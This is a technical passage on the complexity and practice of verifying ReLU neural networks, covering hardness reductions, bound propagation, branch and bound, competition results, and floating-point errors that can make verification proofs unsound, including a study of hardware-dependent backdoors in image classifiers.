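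*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) gives another proof of NP-completeness at width 4, this time with four inputs. The proof uses a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and stacks as many copies as the computation needs. Questions about applying one such network repeatedly, with no limit on the number of times, are even harder.

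### Limiting width and depth together

The width-4 reduction needs many layers. For a formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses, the clause test alone requires 1,600 digit readings, each taking several layers. The original 3SAT reduction uses one hidden layer whose width grows with the formula. Neither construction works if width and depth are limited to constants n and L, because the network then has at most nL ReLU nodes. Enumerating the activation patterns takes 2^(nL) · poly(N) time, which is polynomial regardless of the number of inputs.

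If a network has no hidden identity nodes, limiting its width and depth is equivalent to fixing k, the number of ReLU nodes. But a network with identity nodes can have thousands of them in each of a hundred layers and still have only 20 ReLU nodes, so a limit on k covers more networks than a limit on width and depth.

### Architectures that are easier to verify

Some architectures make verification easier because of how their ReLU nodes are connected. A two-level lattice network computes several affine functions of the inputs, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. ReLU nodes can compute these minima and maxima; for example, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

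Ferlez and Shoukry prove that such networks can be verified in polynomial time when the input dimension d is fixed. With s affine functions, there are at most s(s − 1)/2 hyperplanes where two of the functions are equal. These hyperplanes divide the input space into cells. The order of the functions never changes within a cell, so the output there is a single affine function. The number of cells grows roughly like s^(2d). If the network compares values in pairs, its number of layers grows with s, so the general bound n^(Ld) would not give polynomial time.

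A lattice network can represent any continuous piecewise affine function, including any function a ReLU network can compute. But Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the lattice version of some deep networks needs exponentially more nodes, so verification is polynomial only in the size of the much larger lattice network.

*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) considers specifications that give each output a separate lower limit a and upper limit b. The upper limit is easier to check. The output exceeds b exactly when all the affine functions in some group exceed b, so one linear program per group is enough. The output is below a exactly when every group contains a function below a, which leaves a choice of function in each group. These choices depend only on the s hyperplanes where a function equals a, so the important exponent falls from about 2d to d. In tests on lattice networks,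 the tool was 400 to 1,900 times faster than leading general verifiers.

Networks within the lower limit can still encode 3SAT when d is not fixed. Each clause becomes a group of functions, with 1 − xᵢ for a variable and xᵢ for its negation. Some input with values between 0 and 1 gives an output below 1/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

In an input-convex network, all weights after the first hidden layer are at least 0, so the output is a convex function of the inputs. To find its minimum, we can replace each equation v = max(0, z) with the two inequalities v ≥ z and v ≥ 0. Making v larger than max(0, z) cannot lower the output, so the minimum stays the same. One linear program therefore decides whether the output can fall below a threshold, whatever the values of k, d and L.

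Finding the maximum is harder. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so running the network on all 2ᵈ corners finds it. This is fixed-parameter tractable in d, but computing the maximum is NP-hard when d can grow. For example, a network can take one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex of a graph and output the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLU nodes for each absolute value. At a corner, this sum is the number of edges between vertices set to 0 and vertices set to 1, so maximising it solves the NP-hard maximum cut problem.

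The time needed to compute the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network also depends on how distance is measured. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that the computation takes polynomial time when distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, and 2ᵈ · poly(N) time when distance is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. For Euclidean distance, the problem is W[1]-hard in d.

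### The bounds side by side

The running times below are for reachability. For the first two rows about input-convex networks, the question is whether a single output can cross a threshold.

| What is fixed or restricted | Running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ReLU nodes, k | 2ᵏ · poly(N) | NP-hard if k can grow; whether 2^o(k) · poly(N) is possible is open |
| Input-convex network, output below a threshold | polynomial | none needed |
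| Input-convex network on a box, output above a threshold | 2ᵈ · poly(N) | NP-hard if d can grow |
| Input dimension d and depth L | n^(Ld) · poly(N) | W[L]-hard in d for every fixed L |
| Input dimension d only | no polynomial bound known | NP-hard for d = 1 |
| Depth L only | no polynomial bound known | NP-hard for L = 1 |
| Width 1, one input | polynomial | none needed |
| Width 2 or 3, one input | no polynomial bound known | open |
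| Width 4, one input | no polynomial bound known | NP-hard |
| Width n and depth L | 2^(nL) · poly(N) | NP-hard if either can grow, for n ≥ 4 |
| Two-level lattice network and d | polynomial, with a degree that grows with d | NP-hard if d can grow |

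## Counting only the ReLU nodes that can switch

A ReLU node adds a case to the search only if it is active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others. If u of the k nodes can switch, 2ᵘ linear programs are enough to decide reachability. The other k − u nodes make each program longer but add no programs.

### Stable and unstable nodes

Suppose that on all allowed inputs, the sum z of a ReLU node lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u′. If l ≥ 0, the node is stably active and we can replace it with an identity node. If u′ ≤ 0, it is stably inactive and we can replace it with the constant 0. If l < 0 < u′, the bounds rule out neither state, so a verifier has to treat the node as unstable.

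For example, take the earlier network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ + h₂, where both inputs are between 0 and 1. Add a third node for a second output:

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

The sum of h₃ lies between 1 and 3, so this node is always active. The sums of h₁ and h₂ each range from −1 to 1, so these two nodes can switch. The network therefore has k = 3 but u = 2, and four linear programs are enough instead of eight.

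The total time is 2ᵘ · poly(N). A network with a million ReLU nodes, of which 20 are unstable, needs no more programs than a network with only 20 ReLU nodes. Unlike k, the number u depends on the input specification as well as the network, so the same network can be easy to verify on one set of inputs and hard on another.

### Bounds from interval propagation

Interval propagation computes l and u′ for every node in a single pass through the network, starting from the bounds on the inputs. To find the lower bound l of z = w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ + b, it uses the lower bound of each v with a positive weight and the upper bound of each v with a negative weight. To find the upper bound u′, it uses the opposite bounds. The node's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u′), and these become the bounds for the next layer.

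If the allowed inputs form a box, the bounds in the first hidden layer are exact, because every input can take its worst value at the same time. The inputs to later layers usually depend on each other, which is why bounding h₁ and h₂ separately gave an upper bound of 2 on their sum earlier, although its maximum is 1.

This can make a stable node look unstable. Suppose a node in the next layer computes

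g = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.2)

The sum at node g is never above −0.2, so g is always inactive. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.8, so the verifier treats g as unstable and solves eight programs instead of four. The four extra programs, in which g is active, have no solution, so the answer is still correct.

Interval propagation can classify a stable node as unstable, but it never classifies a node that can switch as stable, because the computed interval always contains the true range of the sum. If it classifies u nodes as unstable, 2ᵘ programs are enough, though the true number of unstable nodes may be much smaller.

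Interval bounds tend to get looser with depth. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically grow exponentially with the number of layers. It also describes a more computationally demanding alternative, which minimises and maximises each node's sum with a separate optimisation program. Finding exact bounds is NP-hard in general, because deciding whether a node's sum can be positive is itself a reachability question.

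### Linear relaxation

Enumerating 2ᵘ patterns is still hopeless when u is 100. Verifiers therefore first try to prove the property without deciding the state of any unstable node. They replace the equation v = max(0, z) with three linear inequalities:

v ≥ 0

v ≥ z

v ≤ u′(z − l)/(u′ − l)

On a graph of v against z, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u′, u′). The ReLU function runs along its two lower sides. The triangle contains every value the node can produce and some it cannot, so the largest output under the relaxation is at least as large as the network's true maximum. If that output is acceptable, the network is safe, and a single linear program covers all 2ᵘ patterns.

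For h₁ and h₂, with l = −1 and u′ = 1, the third inequality is v ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 1/2

Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 1.5. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 2 but still above the true maximum of 1. It proves without any case distinctions that y never reaches 1.6, but it does not prove that g is stable, because 1.5 − 1.2 is positive.

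Many tools use this kind of substitution, known as bound propagation, instead of calling a linear programming solver. Starting from the output, they replace each ReLU node with a linear upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. They can then find the largest value over a box from the signs of the coefficients. For the lower bound they can use v ≥ αz with any α between 0 and 1, adjusting α to get the best result. Graphics processors can do this for thousands of subproblems at once.

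The bounds l and u′ also supply the constants for the mixed-integer program described earlier. As Plate and colleagues note, a stable node needs no switch variable in that program, so the number of switch variables falls from k to u.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxation is too loose to prove a property, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe a loop of this kind:

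1. Take a subproblem. The first one is the whole input set, with no unstable node decided.
2. Bound the output using the linear relaxation. If the bound excludes every forbidden output, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, find the input where the relaxed output is worst and run the real network on it. If the real output is forbidden, return this input as a counterexample.
4. If the real output is allowed, choose an unstable node and split the subproblem in two, with the node active in one and inactive in the other.
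5. Repeat until no subproblems are left. The property is then proved.

Suppose the specification forbids y ≥ 1.2 in the example. The first bound is 1.5, so the property is not yet proved. The relaxed output is worst where x₁ = 1, for instance at (1, 0), but the real output there is only 1. The verifier therefore splits on h₁. When h₁ is inactive, y is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1, so it discards this subproblem without deciding h₂. When h₁ is active, the bound is

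y ≤ x₁ − x₂ + (x₁ + x₂)/2

This can still reach 1.5, so the verifier also splits on h₂. The largest output in each of the two resulting cases is 1, which completes the proof.

The search ended with three cases instead of four, but it computed five bounds, one more than plain enumeration. In general, branch and bound may need up to 2ᵘ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems, about twice as many as there are patterns. It saves work when it discards subproblems early. If u is 100 and the verifier discards a subproblem after ten splits, it has dealt with 2⁹⁰ patterns at once.

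Early discarding is common because a proof rarely needs the exact maximum. The bound only has to fall below the specification's threshold, so a property that holds by a wide margin may need no splits. Each split also tightens the bounds of other nodes, which makes some of them stable. The hardest properties tend to be those that barely hold, because almost any looseness in the bounds forces another split.

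Counting only unstable nodes does not improve the worst case. In the first 3SAT network earlier, the two nodes that test each variable have sums between −1/2 and 1/2, and each clause node has a sum between −2 and 1, so every node is unstable and u equals k. Unless P equals NP, no splitting rule or polynomial-time bounding method can keep the number of subproblems polynomial for every network.

### Discarding more inputs

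A verifier can also split the input box in two instead of fixing a node's state. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as controllers. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work in both kinds of search by discarding inputs that no longer need checking.

The example shows how this works. The relaxation gave y ≤ x₁ + 1/2, so y can reach 1.2 only where x₁ ≥ 0.7. The rest of the square is already safe. On the remaining box, the sums of h₁ and h₂ range from −0.3 to 1, which makes the triangles smaller, and the new bound is

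y ≤ (2x₁ − 0.4)/1.3

This is at most about 1.23, and it rules out all inputs with x₁ below 0.98. On the narrow remaining strip, the bound falls to about 1.02, which proves the property without any splits.

Zhou and colleagues call this version relaxed clipping, because it always keeps the remaining inputs in a box. Their other version, complete clipping, keeps the exact linear constraint and uses it to tighten the bounds of individual nodes. For example, when a split makes a node active, a linear upper bound on that node's sum must be at least 0, which constrains the inputs. A specialised routine for tightening the bounds took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy, even when stopped after ten iterations.

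The team added clipping to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on bound propagation. On the aircraft networks, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 7.15 million to 1.53 million and raised the number of proved properties from 138 to 139. On a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, the number of subproblems fell by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. Fewer subproblems do not always save time. On a set of networks for computer systems, relaxed clipping needed more subproblems than complete clipping (2.7 million versus 2.1 million) but finished sooner (1,194 seconds versus 2,846 seconds).

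A larger test checked the stability of a controller for a simulated drone. The verifier had not finished after three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in about 22 hours, using 1.1 billion subproblems. These searches split the input box, so their running time depends on the volume and dimension of the input set as well as the number of unstable nodes.

Image classifiers have too many inputs for this, so the search splits on nodes instead. On a benchmark of networks for the CIFAR-100 image set, clipping combined with other recent techniques proved 131 properties, while those techniques without clipping proved 121. At most 168 of the properties could be true, so up to 37 true properties remained unproved.

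### Choosing which node to split

The order of the splits can change the size of the search by orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues show that splitting on the node with the widest range can be a poor choice. Suppose one node's sum ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and their sums are 8 and 0 at the input where the relaxed output is worst. The upper side of the triangle is then 1 above the real output for the first node and 2 above it for the second. If both nodes have the same influence on the network's output, splitting on the narrower one removes twice as much error.

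Their method therefore multiplies this gap by the node's influence on the bound to score each node. On one deep network for CIFAR-10, a simpler image set, it lowered the average number of splits from 1,699 to 8 compared with a standard rule. On a wider network, the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884, although the median fell from 5 to 4. Most queries were easy with either rule, and a few very hard ones determined the average.

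Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, instead try several splits before choosing one. Near the start of the search, where a bad choice adds the most work, they simulate two levels of splits for each candidate node and measure the progress. This solved up to 57% more queries. The simulated splits can also show that other nodes are stable. In the example, splitting on h₁ and then on h₂ gives four cases, and h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 in each of them. The sum of g is therefore at most −0.2, which proves that g is inactive on the whole input set.

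Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, use such trials to derive logical rules of the form "if this node is active, that one is inactive". They fix each unstable node in each of its two states in turn, tighten the bounds, and record every other node whose state this forces. A solver for logical formulas can then use the rules to reject a contradictory combination of states before the verifier computes any bounds for it.

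Davis and Wu tested this on 163 queries about the aircraft networks using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, with a 20-minute limit per query. Timeouts fell from 40 to 15, and proved properties rose from 99 to 124. On networks that classify handwritten digits, Marabou proved 137 properties instead of 102. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, it proved more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples. The rules changed the order of the search, and a search for a counterexample can succeed early or late by chance.

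### Making fewer nodes unstable

The easiest way to lower u is to verify a smaller set of inputs. If the inputs form a box that extends by ε in each direction around an input x̄, the sum of a node in the first hidden layer can rise or fall by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The node is unstable exactly when its sum at x̄ is closer to 0 than this amount. For an image with 784 pixels and weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, the sum can change by about 3.9 when ε is 0.1 and 0.4 when ε is 0.01. Many more nodes are stable with the smaller ε, but the proof covers far fewer images.

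Splitting a large input set into small boxes recovers the lost coverage, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input range produces 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs, which is 32 boxes for the five inputs of an aircraft network and about 10²³⁶ for 784 pixels.

In the formula above, smaller weights also make more nodes stable, and engineers can encourage both during training. Plate and colleagues describe how Xiao and colleagues did this in 2019. Alongside a standard penalty on large weights, they added a term to the training objective that favours nodes whose bounds l and u′ have the same sign. This increased the number of stable nodes and made later verification much faster. The method requires control over training, so it does not help with a network that someone else has already trained.

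Even so, the networks that recent verifiers handle often have far too many unstable nodes for every activation pattern to be enumerated. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 nodes, of which 800 to 1,600 (roughly 13% to 26%) are unstable. Excluding the stable nodes therefore removes most of the nodes from the search, but at least 2⁸⁰⁰ patterns remain, more than 10²⁴⁰.

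Training a network to be verifiable also tends to lower its accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for networks trained with interval bounds in the training objective. This objective rewards tight bounds on the output instead of counting stable nodes directly. In the table, ε is the largest change to a pixel as a fraction of its full range, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness. There were 10,000 queries for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

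| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network is nearly two percentage points more accurate than the narrower one but has more than twice as many timeouts. Training for changes four times as large reduced timeouts considerably but lowered accuracy by more than 26 points. The last two rows also test a stronger property, so not all of the difference in certified accuracy comes from the training.

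A third option is to edit the network. Replacing stable nodes with identity nodes or zeros does not change any output on the allowed inputs. If all nodes in a layer are stable, we can merge the whole layer with the next one. Replacing an unstable node with a linear one does change the function. The best line through a node's triangle differs from the real node by at most

−l·u′ / (2(u′ − l))

For h₁ this is 1/4. For a node with l = −0.01 and u′ = 1, it is only about 0.005, so nodes that barely switch are the best candidates. The proof applies only to the edited network, so engineers have to deploy that version and measure its accuracy again.

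The number of unstable nodes is a property of how a network is written, and the same function can have many forms. For example, if z is the sum of the stable node h₃, then

h₃ = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Since z ranges from 1 to 3, this replaces one stable node with two unstable ones without changing any output on the allowed inputs. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites networks this way to produce harder tests for verifiers. In the 2026 competition, the two best tools still solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, which included both original and rewritten networks, but several others solved fewer than half.

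### What complete verifiers can solve

Verification tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which are used for aircraft collision avoidance. In 2017, Reluplex took more than five hours for one of the properties. The standard benchmark now has 186 queries on the 45 networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the queries.

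These results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which all tools run on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. The regular track of 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, came first and solved 3,164 queries (94%).

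Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT came third with 2,679, well behind the top two.

The next table gives the results of the most successful tool on each of several benchmarks. Some time limits are averages.

| Benchmark | Size of the networks | Queries | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
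| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 ReLU nodes | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 128 ReLU nodes | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | up to 700 ReLU nodes | 100 | 100 s | 100% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 1,750 ReLU nodes | 180 | 30 s | 84% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 100 s | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
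| Networks trained for verifiability | seven-layer image classifiers | 60 | 360 s | 63% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries allow changes to only one pixel, which can leave most nodes stable. The small image classifiers have far fewer nodes but were harder to verify within their short time limit.

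The solved shares also depend on how the organisers and proposers chose the queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed queries that a single pass of bound propagation could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. For the networks trained for verifiability, the proposer chose queries from a pool of 60,000, including some on TinyImageNet. α,β-CROWN had failed to solve only 2,994 of the pool (5%) within 1,000 seconds, but the proposer deliberately included some of these failures in the selection.

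Four tools solved all the encoded 3SAT formulas, which have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. The NP-hardness proof uses the same encoding, but the result is consistent with the theory because NP-hardness concerns how the time grows for the worst formulas. Random formulas of this size are also easy for ordinary 3SAT solvers.

A complete verifier's guarantee of an eventual answer does not help an engineer with a deadline if the verifier times out. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, but most of these tools use rounded numbers.

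### What incomplete methods give up

An incomplete verifier stops before it has examined every case. The simplest kind computes one bound for the whole input set and never splits, so it runs in polynomial time even when all k nodes are unstable. If the bound is good enough, the verifier proves the property, and the proof is as valid as a complete verifier's. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and the network may be safe or unsafe.

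Ladner and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, called SuperSimple, in the 2026 competition. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries, or 46%. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Giving up case splitting therefore reduces the number of proofs far more than the number of counterexamples.

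The loss varies greatly between benchmarks. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries about malware classifiers, which almost never required a complete search. It solved 92 of 186 queries about the aircraft networks.

Other methods give up certainty instead. SobolBox, another entry in the competition, samples inputs, searches near them for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if none of the outputs it finds violates it. An input between the samples could still violate the property. Some tools similarly use a statistical method called conformal prediction to give a probabilistic guarantee. Such a guarantee can cover larger networks, but it allows a small chance of error, which verification is meant to exclude.

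## Questions that stay hard without any ReLU nodes

A network made only of identity nodes has k = 0, and a single linear program decides reachability for it. This assumes that each specification is a list of inequalities that must all hold, the inputs are real numbers, the arithmetic is exact, the weights are known, and a yes-or-no answer is enough. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make verification hard, in some cases even for a network that only copies its inputs to its outputs.

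### Specifications that contain "or"

The 3SAT reduction needed ReLU nodes to force each input to be 0 or 1. If specifications can contain the word "or", they can do this without help from the network. Take a network that copies its n inputs to its outputs, and let the input specification require, for every i,

xᵢ = 0 or xᵢ = 1

The output specification has one inequality for each clause. For X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃ it is x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. Some input meets both specifications exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so reachability is NP-hard with k = 0. This hardness result follows directly from the definitions and is not a published theorem about networks. The problem is still in NP, because a certificate can list the option chosen in each "or", which leaves one linear program.

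A two-way "or" in the specification doubles the number of linear programs, just as a ReLU node does, because each is a choice between two linear cases. Verifying a network with k ReLU nodes against a specification with r two-way choices therefore takes 2^(k+r) linear programs, so the running time is still polynomial in N when k and r are constant.

A specification with r choices of s options each becomes sʳ reachability questions. The aircraft property had one choice with four options, so it became four questions, and three choices with ten options each would give 1,000. The number of questions is polynomial in s when r is constant, but r is in the exponent. It probably has to be, because reachability with k = 0 is W[1]-hard in r. The proof encodes the Multicolored Clique problem as such a specification, with one choice per colour. Each option sets one vertex's variable to 1 and the colour's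 other variables to 0. For every two vertices u and v without an edge between them, the inequality xᵤ + xᵥ ≤ 1 prevents both from being chosen.

How the choices combine also matters. A thousand lists of inequalities joined by "or" can be checked one at a time, but a thousand two-way choices joined by "and" have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

### Inputs on a grid

Digital inputs are not arbitrary real numbers. An image file typically stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, so the pixel values are multiples of a step g = 1/255. If the input specification says 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ g, only the values 0 and g remain. The inequality for X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃ becomes

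x₁ + (g − x₂) + x₃ ≥ g

and reachability is again NP-hard with k = 0, this time without any "or". The problem is now 0/1 integer programming, a classic NP-complete problem. This reduction, too, comes straight from the definitions.

A linear program that ignores the grid also allows inputs that are not on it. In this example it would accept xᵢ = g/2 for every i, whatever the formula. If the network computes exactly, the linear program cannot miss a counterexample on the grid, but it may raise a false alarm by returning an input that no image file can contain.

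The usual robustness check remains easy. With k = 0, the difference yᵢ − yⱼ is a single affine function, which reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. If the limits of the box lie on the grid, so does the corner. The hardness comes from constraints that link the inputs. One equation is enough, because deciding whether a weighted sum of 0/1 inputs can equal T is the subset sum problem. Networks with few inputs are also easy to verify, since Hendrik Lenstra's 1983 algorithm solves integer programs in polynomial time for any fixed number of variables.

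Alsmann and colleagues study networks in which every number, including weights and intermediate results, has a limited number of bits. If the weights are already stored in this format, reachability with linear specifications is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because an input is short enough to serve as the certificate, so there is no need to guess an activation pattern. Their hardness proof uses a 3SAT network with ReLU nodes, but the problem is NP-hard even without them. The grid argument still applies because a network that copies its inputs does no arithmetic that could round.

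The same team also considers bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. The problem is still NP-complete for networks stored in the limited format. It becomes harder when the network has rational weights and the problem statement separately gives the number of bits to use. The number 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but each input is then a million bits long, which is too long for a certificate.

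For fixed-point numbers, this version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP and is probably larger. Henzinger and colleagues proved the hardness in 2021, and Alsmann and colleagues added an algorithm that uses polynomial memory. The algorithm reads the digits of the inputs and outputs from last to first, as in addition by hand, and stores only the carries and a few other small quantities. Floating-point numbers must be aligned before they are added, so the method works for them only if the length of the exponent is fixed.

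Alsmann and colleagues argue that the specification language, rather than the limited precision, causes the jump from NP to PSPACE. Their results show that the jump also depends on how the problem states the number of bits, since the same setting is NP-complete with linear specifications. The NP-completeness results are the relevant ones for real formats, which have about 8 to 64 bits.

### Rounding makes identity networks nonlinear

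The common 32-bit floating-point format has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ it contains only even numbers. Suppose one identity node adds 2²⁴ to its input and the next one subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, but in 32-bit arithmetic 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the inputs 0, 1 and 2 produce the outputs 0, 0 and 2, which no affine function can do.

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for every function from floating-point inputs between −1 and 1 to floating-point outputs, some identity network uses rounding to reproduce it exactly. As a corollary, any floating-point program that halts can be imitated by a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues,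 2026) extends the result to almost the whole range of floating-point numbers and to hardware that adds terms in any fixed order, and shows that four layers are enough.

So one linear program may not describe a network that rounds, even when k = 0. These theorems are about what identity networks can represent, and a network that reproduces an arbitrary function has to be about as large as a table of all the function's values. Trained networks are not designed to exploit rounding, so for most networks the practical question is how large the rounding errors get.

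### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neglecting floating point errors leads to false proofs. They searched for inputs that refuted the robustness claims of a complete verifier and constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

Many verifiers now round their bounds outwards so that the bounds enclose the network's exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that these bounds can still miss the deployed network's output, because the deployed network does not compute the exact output. Its result depends on the precision of the hardware and the order in which it adds numbers.

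The experiment used nodes without an activation function as detectors. Let ω be the smallest positive number that doesn't change when 1 is added to it, which is 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. One detector adds 512 ones, then adds ω and subtracts it. Summing from left to right gives 512. If the hardware starts with ω, every added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Another detector computes ω + 1 − ω, which is 0 in the format ω was chosen for and 1 in a more precise one.

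The team built such detectors into a classifier for handwritten digits. With one detector result, the classifier's predictions were unchanged and its accuracy was 98.11%. With the other, the predictions changed and accuracy fell to 0.11%. The team tested three order-based backdoors in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. The easiest backdoor to trigger was active in five environments, the second in one, and the third, based on the 512 ones, in none.

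Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the easiest order-based backdoor, and four detected the second. None detected the third or the precision backdoor. A verifier's bounds would be reliable if it used the same order of operations and precision as the deployed network, provided that both are fixed and known. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the smallest and largest results that any order can produce. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, even for a single sum of known numbers.

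These backdoors require an attacker who chooses the weights and knows the hardware. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both ordinary and manipulated networks, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. It certifies an input as robust if the predicted class leads every other class by more than ε times a Lipschitz constant. For ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or smaller, and found none at the usual values of ε in a search over 8-bit images.

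Murray then added a million to every node in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled this in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but it multiplied the rounding errors by about a million. The accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, the search found an image within ε that the network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network led to 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

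Murray's own certifier also bounds how far rounding can shift the outputs anywhere within ε of the input, and requires a correspondingly larger lead. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The table shows the share of test images that each network classifies correctly and that the certifier proves robust. For the last column, the certifier used a 64-bit run of the network to tighten its bounds.

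| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The check is incomplete, which lets it run in 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. In 16-bit arithmetic, its error bounds are so large that it certifies nothing. The same idea works with enumeration when k is constant. If the largest exact output is below the forbidden threshold by more than rounding can add, the proof also holds for the deployed network.

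A complete verifier for deployed networks would have to analyse the program itself, including every rounding step. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) gave eight general software verifiers 912 verification tasks on neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. Some tasks involved only a single activation function, such as x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, this function never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 just above 15.

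### Faulty weights

Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in the memory that holds a network's weights, and analog hardware stores every weight only approximately. Wurm therefore asks whether a network can reach a forbidden output if each weight may differ from its intended value by up to a small tolerance. Both the weights and the inputs are unknowns in this problem.

If a weight and the value it multiplies are both unknown, the node's equation contains a product of unknowns, which a linear program cannot express. The argument for short counterexamples fails as well. Consider an identity network whose only input is fixed at 1, with three uncertain weights a, b and q. Two nodes output a and b. The network uses q twice, once to output q itself and once to output q · a. Let the output specification require

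a = 2b, q = b and q · a = 1

Together these give 2b² = 1, so b = 1/√2 and a = √2. If the tolerances allow a between 1.41 and 1.42, and b and q between 0.70 and 0.71, exactly one fault satisfies the specification, and its values of a and b are irrational.

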